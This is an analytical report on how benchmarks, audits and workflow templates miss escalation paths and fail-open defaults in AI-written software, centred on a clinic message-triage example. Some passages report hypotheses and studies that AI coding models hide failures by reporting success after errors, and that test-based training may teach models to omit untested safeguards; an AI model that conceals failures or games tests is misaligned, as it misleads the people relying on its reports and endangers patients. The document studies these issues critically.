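RealBench uses much larger tasks. Its 61 tasks come from real Python projects, and the model receives a description of each project and diagrams of its parts. Programmers wrote about 50 tests per project. The best of six models, all from 2025 or earlier, passed 19.39% of tests on average. The models were good at creating the parts named in the diagrams, but the code inside them often had logic errors.

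These tests can reveal when a model omits something that the original project does, but they are less likely to reveal something that the original developers also forgot. When a project had no written requirements, the researchers wrote them from its code, and they drew the diagrams from the code too. RealBench reports that its tests run 79.76% of the lines of code, which is thorough for a benchmark. But a missing escalation path has no lines, so it can't lower that figure.

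### Benchmarks for generated workflows

Benchmarks for workflow tools are closer to the clinic's problem, because many workflows assign tickets or send messages. *FLOW-BENCH* (Duesterwald, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 tests adapted from workflow templates on the automation platforms IBM App Connect and Zapier. Each test gives the model an instruction and sometimes an existing workflow to change.

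The researchers wanted workflows that a user could describe in a few sentences, so they discarded or shortened those with several levels of nested conditions. They also removed the events that start a workflow. Both choices make the tests easier to write and grade, but an escalation path often consists of nested conditions, such as "if the case is urgent and if nobody has responded".

FLOW-BENCH represents workflows in a small part of Python that has assignments, if-statements, loops and function calls. It includes steps for people, such as a manager's approval, but no statement for catching an error. Its main score is the share of workflows that exactly match the expected one, so a model that added a sensible step to handle an approval that never comes would presumably be marked wrong. The best model, Mistral-large, scored 83% when the examples in its prompt could use the same actions as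 the answer and 79% when they could not.

The IBM study by Wrenn and colleagues mainly measures structural validity, which a correctly built escalation branch does not affect. Its 29 requests cover jobs such as closing network ports, installing patches and collecting monitoring data.

The paper also compares two ways of building the workflow. Generating it in one piece gave valid results in 31.5% to 82.8% of runs, depending on the model. Building it in stages raised this to between 74.1% and 97.8%. If the plan in the staged version contains no branch for an unanswered alert, no later step is designed to add one.

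### What an extra branch does to the score

ServiceNow's tool was the one given a request to find every incident assigned to a user who has become inactive and reassign it to that user's manager. Marquez Ayala and colleagues show the workflow for this request, which has four steps:

```
When a user changes from active to inactive:
  Look up the incidents assigned to that user
  For each incident:
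    Update the incident: assign it to the user's manager
```

If a departing employee's manager left last month, the workflow assigns the employee's incidents to the manager's inactive account. It won't run again to correct this, because it starts only when a user changes from active to inactive, and the manager's record changed a month ago. If both people leave on the same day and the manager's account is closed first, the incidents also stay assigned to the manager. If the employee's account is closed first, they go to the manager and then, when that account closes, to the manager's own manager.

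A critical incident has another problem. The workflow gives it a new owner but sends no message, so it waits until the manager happens to look at the list. A more careful version could check whether the manager is active and otherwise assign the incident to the service desk:

```
Constructed for illustration.

When a user changes from active to inactive:
  Look up the incidents assigned to that user
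  For each incident:
    If the manager is active:
      Update the incident: assign it to the manager
    Else:
      Update the incident: assign it to the service desk
```

ServiceNow's researchers score a generated workflow with a measure called Flow Similarity, or FlowSim. They draw the generated workflow and the reference workflow as trees, with each step as a node and nested steps as branches. They then compute the tree edit distance, which *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) defines as the lowest total cost of turning one tree into the other by changing individual nodes. Each change usually costs one. Bechard, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *StarFlow*, a ServiceNow project that turns sketches into workflows, give the formula:

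FlowSim = 1 − (edit distance) / (nodes in generated workflow + nodes in reference)

For a simple calculation, count one node for the workflow as a whole and one for each step, ignore the details inside the steps, and let every change cost one. The four-step reference then has five nodes. The careful version has eight, because it adds an "if", an "else" and another update. Removing those three nodes gives the reference, so the distance is 3:

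FlowSim = 1 − 3 / (8 + 5) ≈ 0.77

The table compares this with other possible answers to the same request.

| Generated workflow | Nodes | Distance | FlowSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Finds the incidents but reassigns none | 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Checks whether the manager is active | 8 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Also messages the duty manager about critical incidents | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |

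In this calculation, a workflow that does nothing with the incidents scores higher than either of the careful ones. The actual figures would differ, because the real measure also counts the details inside each step, and Bechard and colleagues weight changes to actions more heavily than changes to details. But adding any step to a perfect match raises the distance above zero and lowers the score below 1. *StarFlow* also reports Component Match, which is the number of components two workflows share divided by the total number found in either. For the version that checks on the manager, it would fall from 1 to 0.6.

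*Turning Conversations into Workflows* (2025) uses a similar measure for customer-service workflows. The score is one divided by the number of edits needed to match the reference. Removing an extra step counts as an edit, so three extra steps alone would give a score of one third.

Expert ratings give reasonable support for using FlowSim. Marquez Ayala and colleagues asked experts to rate 30 generated workflows from 0 to 10, and the ratings correlated with FlowSim scores at between 0.76 and 0.83. However, the experts rated how well each workflow represented the request, so their ratings don't measure whether it can handle a manager who has left. The researchers acknowledge that one request can have several good workflows and suggest using more than one reference. Bechard and colleagues suggest running the workflows and checking the results. Extra references would help only if one included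 an escalation branch, and running the workflows would help only if a test included an inactive manager.

The measure would also penalise a missing branch, but only if the reference contained that branch, and one published reference lacks a branch it needs. *Generating a Low-code Complete Workflow via Task Decomposition and RAG* (Marquez Ayala and Béchard, 2024) describes a request to find the user responsible for each new incident of the highest priority and, if that user has a manager, email the manager a reminder. The reference workflow checks for a manager and sends the email, but it has no "else" branch. If the user has no manager, the workflow notifies no one, and a model that reproduces this workflow gets a perfect score.

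This reference workflow matches its request, which doesn't say what to do if there is no manager. For most of ServiceNow's data, people wrote the request to describe a finished workflow. If the workflow had an escalation branch, they would normally have mentioned it. Such data can show whether a model builds an escalation branch when the user requests one, but it is much less useful for showing whether a model adds one without being asked.

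### Why a random sample misses rare cases

A clinic or benchmark developer could instead build tests from past records. This avoids relying on someone's imagination, but a small sample may contain no rare cases. If one case in 1,000 is urgent, the chance that a randomly drawn case isn't urgent is 0.999. The chance that 200 independent draws contain no urgent case is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%

A program that ignored urgency would pass all 200 tests about four times in five. A test set would need nearly 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one urgent case.

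Urgent messages are more common in the example clinic, at 5%, so 200 messages would almost certainly include some. But the timeout matters only when the nurse fails to respond to an urgent message. If she misses one urgent message in 100, that happens once in 2,000 messages. The chance that 200 records contain no such case is about 90%, and a 95% chance of including one would require about 6,000 records.

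Even 6,000 records would not help if each one contained only the message and its correct label. Someone would also have to record whether the nurse responded, and then reproduce in the test the cases where she did not. The clinic's original program does not store acknowledgements, so its records could not show whether she responded.

The calculation assumes independent draws, but real emergencies often come in groups, as when a server failure triggers fifty alerts in an hour. A sample from a few ordinary days would then miss them more often than calculated. A tester who knows that urgent cases matter can avoid this by deliberately including some, or by using a tool that generates its own sequences of events.

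### An experiment with a rule missing from the sample

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied what happens when a sample misses a rule that matters. He had language models write programs that simulate simple physical systems. One system is a cart on a track with a wall that the written description doesn't mention. The model also receives recorded runs of the real system, and its program passes the test if it reproduces those runs. Another program, called a planner, then uses the simulation to decide how to drive the cart.

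If a random run hits the wall with probability r, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

Aguilar Martín defines the danger as the expected loss from a wrong program that passes the test. If loss and acceptance are uncorrelated, this equals the average loss from the programs that get used multiplied by the chance of acceptance. If the acceptance test uses fresh runs, independent of the ones the model learned from, a wrong program passes only when both sets miss the wall, so the exponents add. With 100 runs in each set, the exponent is 200, which gives the same formula as for the 200 past cases. For a given number of acceptance runs, fresh runs therefore catch more errors than runs the model has already seen.

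The cart earns a small reward on the left of the track, while the larger reward on the right is behind the wall. A planner whose simulation lacks the wall drives right and gets stuck. It did so in every episode of the experiments and lost nearly all the reward it could have earned.

For the cart and for a pendulum with a stop, every sample without a collision led to an accepted program that lacked the rule. When the sample contained a collision, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. But when the hidden rule was that a moving object freezes in a region of a two-dimensional surface, they recovered it in none of 156 attempts, even though the samples contained examples of it. More data and different prompts did not solve the problem. When the researcher supplied the region's shape and location, the model found the remaining number in all 20 trials.

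The formula applies to any acceptance test that uses independent samples, including tests of triage software. The rest of the paper is harder to apply because its experiments cover simulated machines, not workflows. A planner searching for the best route may be led to the error every time. Patients do not seek out a missing timeout, so the clinic's program would fail only as often as nurses miss urgent messages.

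Aguilar Martín notes that when the sample lacks a rule, the model can still get it from the specification or from what it already knows. The models had little reason to expect a wall on the track, but they have surely read about nurses who miss messages, so the cart result is too pessimistic as a prediction for clinic software.

The results for the frozen region suggest that adding one example of an unanswered alert to the tests may not be enough for a model to work out the full escalation rule, particularly if the rule depends on several things, such as urgency, time of day and who is on duty. The analogy is loose, and a clinic could avoid the problem by writing the rule down.

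### Whether training on such tests has an effect

Companies also train coding models by reinforcement learning on tasks with tests. A program that passes the tests earns a reward, and training makes similar programs more likely. If no test covers an unanswered alert, a program with a timeout earns no more than one without it. If the extra code sometimes makes the program fail another test, the program earns less on average. Models could therefore learn to leave out anything the task doesn't mention.

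This is a hypothesis. Pereira found that GPT-5.4 almost never added exception handling unless the prompt asked for it, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but the small problems in that study often needed none. Models also learn from code written by people, who leave out escalation paths too, so a low rate of escalation paths in generated code would not show that the tests caused it.

Marquez Ayala and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained a small model on ServiceNow workflows and reported that its training data lacked the step that asks someone for approval and had few workflows started by a service-level agreement. Steps for catching errors were common. If a model simply did best on what it had seen most, the trained model should have had its largest advantage on error handling.

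The results went against the hypothesis. On requests involving service-level agreements, the trained model scored 69.6, compared with 58.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 52.2 for GPT-4o, neither of which had the extra training. On requests involving error handling, it scored 62.2, behind Gemini's 68.6 but ahead of GPT-4o's 50.4. Each group had only five requests, so these differences may be due to chance. The scores also measure how well models build workflows whose references contain these features, whereas the hypothesis concerns features that nobody requests.

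Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and adding tests for unanswered alerts to only one copy's training. They could then ask both copies to write new kinds of alerting software, without mentioning escalation, and compare how often each includes a timeout for unanswered alerts.

### Hidden tests for robustness

One could object that this criticism is out of date, because some benchmarks now hide tests for unusual cases from the model. HumanEval+ adds automatically generated tests to HumanEval's tasks. AgentSWE's hidden cases cover clauses that its examples don't illustrate. SWE-Clar tests some failure handling, and TiGanEval grades requirements that the user never states.

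These tests make it harder for a program that handles only the happy path to score well. The ones described here mostly cover unusual inputs, written clauses and facts that an agent can find in a project's records, so a program could pass them all and still wait forever for a nurse to respond. Even when a test is hidden from the model, a person still has to think of the case it covers.

A benchmark could test what a program does when the nurse doesn't respond to an urgent message. The grader would simulate a clock and a phone, send the message and leave it unanswered. Since the task text gives no time limit, the test could not fairly require a second text after exactly five minutes. It could accept any program that contacts someone else within, say, half an hour, or that refuses to start without a second contact.

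The grader has to know how the program reads the time, sends a text and records an acknowledgement, but specifying a function called `acknowledge` in the task text gives the model a strong hint that somebody might not acknowledge. The model could instead design its own program, and a person or another model could then connect it to the simulated phone. That would make each test slower and more expensive, and whoever connects the program would have to avoid repairing it.

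## Audits of AI-written code: error handling and default values

Researchers can also audit published AI-written code for missing failure handling. Most of these audits examine technical error handling, which is what a program does when a request fails, such as when the phone network rejects the clinic's text. An unanswered text raises no error, so these audits are only indirect evidence about escalation. But a technical error can also cause an escalation failure if the failed request leaves an urgent case marked as routine.

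### Whether AI-written code hides its failures

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that AI-written code tends to fail silently: it keeps running and reports success after something has gone wrong. In his example, a function that fails to save some data catches the error, logs a warning and returns "ok" anyway. He suggests that training on human ratings causes this, because raters penalise a crash more than a wrong result. This is a hypothesis, like the idea that test-based training teaches models to leave out escalation. Parris proposes testing it by comparing models before and after training on human ratings.

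AIRA is a set of 15 checks, 13 of which run automatically. The checks cover errors that a program catches and ignores, success messages after a failure, lost audit records, unsupervised background jobs, and retries that could repeat an action such as a payment. None covers cases where a person fails to respond.

In the main comparison, Parris scanned 955 files from coding agents' pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) and 955 human-written files matched to them by language and size. The agents' files came from AIDev, a public dataset of such pull requests. The scanner flagged 415 high-severity problems in the agents' files and 231 in the human ones, or 0.435 and 0.242 per file. The agents' rate was higher in all three languages, by a factor of 1.4 in TypeScript, 1.9 in JavaScript and 2.3 in Python.

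The individual checks give a more mixed picture. The table shows the failures that Parris reports for six of them.

| Check | Agents' files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught and ignored | 263 | 185 |
| Safeguards relaxed outside live use | 23 | 13 |
| Unsupervised background jobs | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded results presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Empty results that could mean failure or no data | 30 | 32 |

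A general tendency to hide failures should show up in most of these rows, but the only large difference is in ignored errors. That difference, about 1.4 to 1, also appeared in an earlier pilot with 300 files per group. Parris accepts that the results don't support the strongest version of his claim.

Even the narrower result has weaknesses. The matching did not account for what the software does, and a program that makes many network requests has more errors to catch than one that does arithmetic. The human files came from 279 projects and the agents' files from only 135, so a few projects could have had more influence on the agents' total. A single file can also change a result. In the pilot, one file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity problems in the human TypeScript group, and excluding it reversed the TypeScript result. Parris gives no margin of error for the main comparison.

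Parris built the scanner himself and has not measured how often it is wrong. He notes that some of the patterns it flags are deliberate. When he had a language model apply the same checks to three files, it passed two of them on every check they had failed in the scan. Parris takes this as a sign that models also overlook hidden failures when reviewing code. Without a person's review of those files, it is equally possible that the scanner flags too much.

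### Counts from pull requests

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source pull requests written with AI to 150 written by people alone. Gaps in error handling, such as missing checks for empty values and incomplete exception logic, were nearly twice as common in the AI group. Across all categories, the AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request and the human group 6.45. CodeRabbit sells a code review tool and recommends it at the end of the report, so it benefits from reporting a large difference.

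CodeRabbit could not confirm who had written each change. It looked for signs of AI use, such as commit messages or files left by AI coding tools, and assumed that humans had written the rest. The "human" group may therefore contain some AI-written code, which would probably make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. CodeRabbit sorted the issues into its own categories and compared the number per 100 pull requests. This number also depends on the size of the changes, because longer ones have room for more mistakes.

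The error-handling result has also been misreported. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article that CodeRabbit sponsored and wrote, describes AI pull requests as almost twice as likely to check for errors, the opposite of the report's finding. The report's account is more likely to be right, since it lists the omissions and recommends stricter rules for exception handling.

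Agents did better than people on some other measures. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, all from the AIDev dataset Parris used. Among those he could scan, 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of the human ones contained a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code. Developers reversed 11.5% of human changes within 90 days of accepting them, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate.

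Kraishan did not measure error handling, and developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem. A missing timeout may go unnoticed for months. But his results make it hard to argue that agents' code is worse in general, and the gap between Codex and Devin suggests that an average over all agents may not describe any of them well.

Two larger counts show how much the results depend on the scanner. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports 484,366 issues in 302,579 AI-written commits. Broad exception handling, which catches every kind of error in the same way, made up 8.5% of the issues. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that exception-handling problems were under 0.1% of the maintainability flaws in Java code from five models. The studies also differ in the languages and definitions they use, and neither figure shows whether human-written code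 has fewer of these problems.

In *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023), ChatGPT's code for 81 of 92 programming tasks had incomplete exception handling, and some of the code used exception handling where it did not belong. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found 43.1% of model-written code less robust than a human version of the same function. The gap was larger for ordinary checks, such as testing a value before using it, than for exception handling. For the clinic, this suggests looking at how the program treats an unexpected label as well as how it catches errors.

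### How an urgent message becomes routine

In the clinic's original program, a failed call to the language model stops `receive` before the message enters the queue. Suppose that the manager asks for a version that "keeps working if the model is unavailable" and receives this:

```python
# Constructed for illustration; not the output of any model.
def receive(message):
    message.label = "routine"
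    try:
        answer = ask_model("Is this urgent? Answer yes or no: " + message.text)
        if answer.strip().lower() == "yes":
            message.label = "urgent"
    except Exception:
        pass
    queue.append(message)
```

If the model service is down when a man writes that his chest hurts, the first line of the function still labels his message "routine". `ask_model` then raises an error, so Python skips the rest of the `try` block, including the line that would have changed the label. `except Exception` catches any kind of error, and `pass` does nothing. The message joins the queue as routine and ends up in the folder that staff read during the day. If the program has priority routing, the message waits longer than it would in a plain queue. The program writes no log entry and alerts nobody.

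This version improves on the original in that the message at least reaches a folder. But the original's error might have appeared on a screen or in a log, while this version leaves no trace of the failure. The nurse is also unlikely to notice the outage, because she could easily mistake four hours without an urgent text for a quiet morning. At nine messages an hour, 5% of them urgent, she can expect an average of 1.8 urgent texts in four hours. The chance of getting none is e^(−1.8), or about one in six, even when everything works.

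An unexpected reply has the same effect without raising any error. Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, tested two widely used libraries for calling language models against a simulated provider that failed in scripted ways. When the provider sent a response containing no answer, one library, Spring AI, passed on an empty reply and recorded a success. Both libraries treated a reply that was cut off partway as complete. The clinic's program would file the message as routine after an empty reply, because an empty reply is not "yes". A scanner that looks for ignored errors would not flag that path.

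A provider can also accept a request and never reply. With default settings, the libraries Spring AI and LangChain4j took 243 and 181 seconds, respectively, to give up. *Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code* (2026) reports that Strands, a popular toolkit for building AI agents, made up to six attempts when the provider was overloaded but had no time limit on its calls to the model. Nobody has established whether people or AI wrote these defaults, so they are not evidence about AI-written code. However, a program that a model writes on top of such a library will inherit them unless the model sets its own limit. No study seems to have counted missing timeouts in code known to be AI-written.

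Software that monitors other software can fail open too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system that regularly checked its own rules. The summary counted only checks with the status "fail", so when a check crashed and had the status "error", the audit still reported that all the rules held. In a related fault, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. A similar default in a hospital's software sent medical orders to a queue that nobody watched.

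Tests often miss the branch that catches an error. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of projects that had accepted changes from coding agents. The tests never ran 81.0% of the Python lines that agents had added inside `try` and `except` blocks. For Java the figure was 86.0%, but based on only 43 lines. Python code in general was poorly tested, with 63.1% of simple assignments missed, and the study did not compare agents' code with code written by people. If the clinic's program is typical, its `except` branch may not run until the first real outage.

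Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, studied 4,550 pull requests by agents in 81 projects. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the projects, although they wrote more log statements when they did change it. Developers rarely gave instructions about logging, and agents failed to follow 67% of the requests to add it.

### Sending the case to a person

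A safer version starts with the label "unclear". In the rewritten request, the clinic asked for messages with that label to be texted to staff under the same five-minute limit as urgent ones.

```python
# Constructed for illustration; not the output of any model.
LABELS = {"yes": "urgent", "no": "routine"}

def receive(message):
    message.label = "unclear"
    try:
        answer = ask_model("Is this urgent? Answer yes or no: " + message.text,
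                           time_limit=20)
        reply = answer.strip().lower().rstrip(".")
        message.label = LABELS.get(reply, "unclear")
    except Exception as error:
        write_log("Classifier failed", error)
    queue.append(message)
```

The function now marks a message as routine only if the reply is a plain "no". If there is an error, an empty reply or "I cannot tell", it marks the message as unclear and a person reads it. Both versions catch every kind of error, so a scanner might flag both, although only the first hides an urgent case.

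The 20-second limit is a compromise, because a program can't distinguish a slow provider from a dead one until a reply starts to arrive. Klymenko also built a layer that adds stricter rules to both libraries. With a three-second limit on the first part of a reply, that layer timed out on a working provider that took 8.5 seconds to start. For the clinic, a limit that is too short produces an unnecessary text, and one that is too long delays an urgent message.

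The larger burden falls on the staff. If the classifier answered "I cannot tell" to 7.8% of messages, the share that referred to unstated context in Basu and colleagues' sample, staff would receive 0.7 extra texts an hour, more than doubling the usual 0.45. During an outage, every message would be treated as unclear, so the nurse would receive nine texts an hour, 20 times the usual number, and the text about chest pain would look like all the others. If nobody pressed "I have this", the second nurse and the physician would receive the same nine texts.

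An outage is easier to handle as a single event. After three failed calls in a row, for example, the program could stop texting about individual messages and send one alert that somebody needs to read the inbox directly. That alert needs an acknowledgement and a timeout like any other. The clinic also has to free someone to read the inbox, which would take most of a nurse's time.

### Finding the missing check and writing it

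A model that repairs such a program has to identify the missing condition and then write code that handles it. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests the second step. The researchers took 304 Java methods from 75 projects and removed the code that rejects an invalid situation, such as starting a service that is already running. They gave each model the stripped method and the developers' tests for the missing behaviour. These tests included an example of that behaviour, so the models did not have to discover that something was missing. The researchers' tool, ExCoder, adds information about the project, including which functions and variables the new code can use.

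GPT-5 Mini's code passed all the developers' tests on the first attempt 82.7% of the time without the ExCoder tool and 95.0% with it. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 32b, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 73.4% to 85.9%. Two programmers and a coding agent then compared Qwen's passing code with the original and found that it did the same thing for 54.6% of all methods without ExCoder and 65.1% with it.

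About a quarter of the code that passed the tests was wrong. In nearly two thirds of these errors, the new check let through cases that the original rejected. For example, a video post in one project can contain either a file or an embed code. The original code rejects a file if any embed code is set, even an empty one. Qwen's version allowed the file when the embed code was empty, but it passed because the only test used the word "something" as the embed code.

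A test for the clinic could fail in the same way. It might make the classifier reply "I cannot tell" and check that staff receive a text. A model could pass that test with code that looks for the words "cannot tell" but still files an empty reply as routine.

Some of Qwen's other attempts identified the condition correctly but failed because they used functions that don't exist, and others failed because they checked the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues do not report how often each happened. Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CATCHALL*, come closer to separating understanding from implementation. They had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write error handlers for Android apps. With the best method, the models identified the intended response in 60.1% of cases, but only 29% of the handlers passed their tests on the first attempt. The second figure comes from a smaller set of projects,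 so the two are only roughly comparable. The models were also told which piece of code needed a handler.

Models do much worse when nothing points to the problem. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on real changes to 35 open-source projects. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks as described but avoided the unstated defects in only 14.8%. The benchmark does not penalise unnecessary precautions, so an agent could raise its score by adding checks everywhere. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tests for unnecessary precautions with pairs of tasks in which the same precaution is appropriate in one and unnecessary in the other.

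The 14.8% figure is probably the closest of these to the clinic's situation, because the agents had to anticipate a problem the task did not mention. However, the benchmark includes only defects that project maintainers eventually found, so it could leave out a missing timeout that nobody had noticed.

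## Surveys of published workflows and of software built by clinicians

Many people build alerting software on automation platforms without writing code. Users of n8n, an open-source platform, connect ready-made steps, called nodes, on a screen. One node starts the workflow, for example when an email arrives, and others query a language model, test a condition or send a message. Users can publish a workflow as a template for others to copy. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, a June 2026 study, covers 6,003 of these templates.

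All of the workflows contain a language model, but the study does not show that a model built any of them, and people may have assembled every one by hand. The study is therefore evidence of what workflow builders in general include, and only indirect evidence of what a model would include if a clinic asked it for a workflow.

### Reading error handling from a workflow file

n8n saves each workflow as a file that lists its nodes, their settings and the connections between them. The entry below, constructed for illustration, is for a node that texts the nurse through the messaging service Twilio.

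```json
{
  "name": "Text the nurse",
  "type": "n8n-nodes-base.twilio",
  "retryOnFail": true,
  "maxTries": 3,
  "onError": "continueRegularOutput"
}
```

If Twilio rejects the text, n8n tries up to three times. If every attempt fails, the last setting makes the workflow continue to the next node. The researchers wrote a program that looks for settings like these and for nodes that only handle errors. It would record both settings, although neither does anything when the text arrives and the nurse doesn't respond.

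The program found error handling in 1,829 workflows (30%), at 5,383 places in total. The table shows what it found there.

| Error handling | Count |
|---|---|
| Continue, or take another branch, after an error | 2,608 |
| Retry a failed step | 1,854 |
| Pass on output even if the step produced none | 1,575 |
| Stop the workflow and report an error | 111 |
| Start a separate workflow when one fails | 100 |
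| Handle a failure in a sub-workflow | 31 |

The counts add up to more than 5,383, presumably because one node can have several settings. Most of these settings are local and quick to switch on. Separate error workflows, which could alert someone to a failure, are rare.

Some of these settings can make a workflow less safe. If the clinic's classifier failed and the workflow continued without a label, the result could be the same fail-open default as in the Python version that ignored errors. The study would still count that workflow as having error handling. Other workflows in the same row of the table send failed cases to a separate branch, where a person might see them. The published counts combine both kinds, so the 30% figure does not measure how many workflows handle errors well.

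The researchers also checked how much of the error handling concerned the language model. They followed the connections backwards from each instance of error handling and counted it as related to the model if they reached a model before any other tool or error handler. This left 684 workflows, or 11% of the total. The method classifies error handling by its position, which may not match its purpose. For example, a retry on "Text the nurse" could count because the classifier comes just before it, even though the retry only protects against a fault at Twilio.

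### Human approval

The study also looked for workflows in which a person must approve the model's output before it leads to an outside action, such as sending an email. The program followed the connections forward from each model for up to six steps, looking for an approval node or a phrase such as "wait for approval". It found an approval step in 167 workflows (2.78%). In another 1,592 (26.5%), the output could reach an outside service with no check. In 2,509 (41.8%), the output first passed through program logic, such as an if-node.

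The share of workflows that leave the decision to a person is probably higher than 2.78%. The researchers note that saving a reply as a draft also preserves human control, and a workflow can do this without an approval node. They checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the program traced the paths correctly. A random sample of that size would contain only five or six workflows with an approval step, so the check is limited evidence about them.

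An approval step only delays an action until somebody agrees to it, so it is not an escalation path either. An escalation, such as a text that wakes an engineer at night, may need no approval, and an approval request can wait forever if its only recipient is on holiday. The study did not count time limits on human replies, so neither 167 nor 684 can be taken as the number of workflows with an escalation path.

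Many of the workflows don't need one. Generating text, such as reports or marketing posts, was the most common main task (31%). Classification, the task closest to triage, was the main task in only 581 workflows (9.7%), and the study does not report their error handling separately.

### An urgent email and an unanswered request

One of the study's example workflows checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, and a model labels each new message as high priority, an inquiry or a billing matter. For a high-priority message, GPT-4 drafts a short reply with clarifying questions, and the workflow saves the draft in the original thread. An email that arrives just after a check waits almost 15 minutes for the next one.

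Supira's page for the template, *Gmail email classifier with GPT-4 auto-generated draft replies*, lists five steps, ending with saving the draft. None of them sends an alert, though Supira suggests combining the template with Slack alerts. scrapernode's copy of the page, on another site, also lists the node types, which are Gmail, OpenAI and text-classifier nodes, with no separate messaging service. The workflow as described therefore gives an urgent email a label and a draft reply but does nothing more to bring it to anyone's attention. The owner may still see Gmail's ordinary notification of new mail, which an unimportant email could also trigger.

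This may be enough for a freelancer who reads email all day, and it means that a person reads each reply before it goes out. But if the owner is away, an email marked high priority can go unanswered as long as any other. Other templates do alert the user. Craig's *Smart Email Manager with Gmail, GPT-4 Classification & Auto-Responses* lists an instant alert for urgent messages among its features.

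Another of the study's examples has a timeout. A user submits text through a form, a model improves it, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer on Slack or by email to approve for publication. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the workflow escalates the request to a manager. Sarvia explains in *Production AI Playbook* that the person who sets up the template can choose the time limit.

n8n's guide to this template, n8n's *Production AI Playbook*, explains how the timeout works. When the limit expires, the workflow resumes with no approval data attached, and the next node has to check for that:

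```
Constructed from the guide's description.

Ask the reviewer to approve, and wait up to 4 hours
If there is no response data:    email the manager
Else if the reviewer approved:   publish the text
Else:                            handle the rejection
```

The guide also describes a simpler workflow that only checks whether the reviewer approved the draft. If a builder added a time limit to that workflow and left the check unchanged, a request that nobody saw would probably follow the branch for rejected drafts. The manager would hear nothing, and someone reading the log might think that a person had made a decision.

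The guide recommends time limits of two to four hours for routine approvals and 24 hours for strategic decisions. It also advises builders to test their timeouts, because "it's easy to build the happy path and forget edge cases", such as a reviewer on vacation or an email in the spam folder. Builders must turn on the time limit themselves, or a workflow can wait indefinitely.

Even this template would be inadequate for the clinic. None of the three descriptions includes a time limit for the manager's reply, so escalation seems to end after one email. If the manager doesn't reply, leaving an article unpublished does little harm, but a patient at the clinic would still be waiting.

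These two examples show that templates differ, but they don't show how often either design occurs. The approval template is a training exercise written to teach timeouts. Public templates are often demonstrations, and someone who copies Supira's may add an alert before using it. Most workflows that businesses rely on are private. A workflow file also doesn't show whether a fallback branch ever runs, or whether it works when it does.

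### Clinicians who build software by prompting

Some clinicians and medical researchers now build their own tools by describing them to a model. *The VIBE-HI framework* describes a researcher who built a protein analysis platform with four prompts, in under ten minutes and for less than two dollars. Ophthalmologists used prompts to develop a formula for planning laser eye surgery, based on data from 1,268 eyes. In March 2026, Epic, which sells hospital record systems, announced a no-code platform that lets any health system staff member configure AI agents.

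The framework sorts such projects into four tiers, from green to red, based on four questions: whether the tool handles patient data, whether it informs treatment, whether the clinician can check its output, and how many people it affects. The riskiest answer determines the tier.

The clinic's program handles patient data, so it is at least in the orange tier, where an engineer has to help build and test the software. It arguably belongs in the red tier, because nobody checks a "routine" label before the message goes into the folder. There, engineers write the code, but the clinician supplies the requirements and would still have to think of the unanswered text unless an engineer asked about it.

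The framework's quality measures might not reveal the gap either. One, comprehension coverage, is the share of the code that the person responsible can explain. The clinic's manager could learn to explain every line of the original program and score 100% without noticing the missing timeout. Another measure tests whether software fails safely when the model has invented a function, a package or some logic, but a text can go unanswered even when the model has invented nothing.

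VIBE-HI is a proposal that nobody has tested in practice. Its worked examples are the protein platform, teaching tools, the eye-surgery formula and a hypothetical decision-support system, none of which sorts messages or sends alerts. The paper mentions a triage tool only as an example of software with a security flaw that could expose patient data.

According to the paper, published in July 2026, there were not yet any known documented clinical incidents caused by vibe-coded tools because such tools are new. Incidents may also be hard to trace to these tools, since a report could mention an unanswered alert but not who or what wrote the software.

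In *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, Wang, Beaudry and colleagues (2026) at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York describe how a physicist with no web development experience replaced an old program for tracking the radioactive seeds that doctors implant to treat cancer. The physicist used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and wrote no code. For each feature, the physicist described what was needed, approved a plan in plain language and tried out the result. The work took about 13 hours and 115 prompts.

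The program met all eight requirements that the team had written beforehand, including an automatic alert when a calibration factor used to measure the seeds' strength is close to expiring. The paper describes reminders on the program's main screen but does not mention sending the alert to a particular person, recording an acknowledgement or contacting anyone else. That may be adequate for an inventory that staff open whenever seeds arrive, but not for a patient's message, which can't wait until someone opens the program.

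The team later asked colleagues with minimal coding experience to change the program. One of them added an error message for when the data file is inaccessible, using one prompt and less than ten minutes. The program had apparently met every written requirement without this message. A timeout may be just as easy to add once someone thinks to ask for it.

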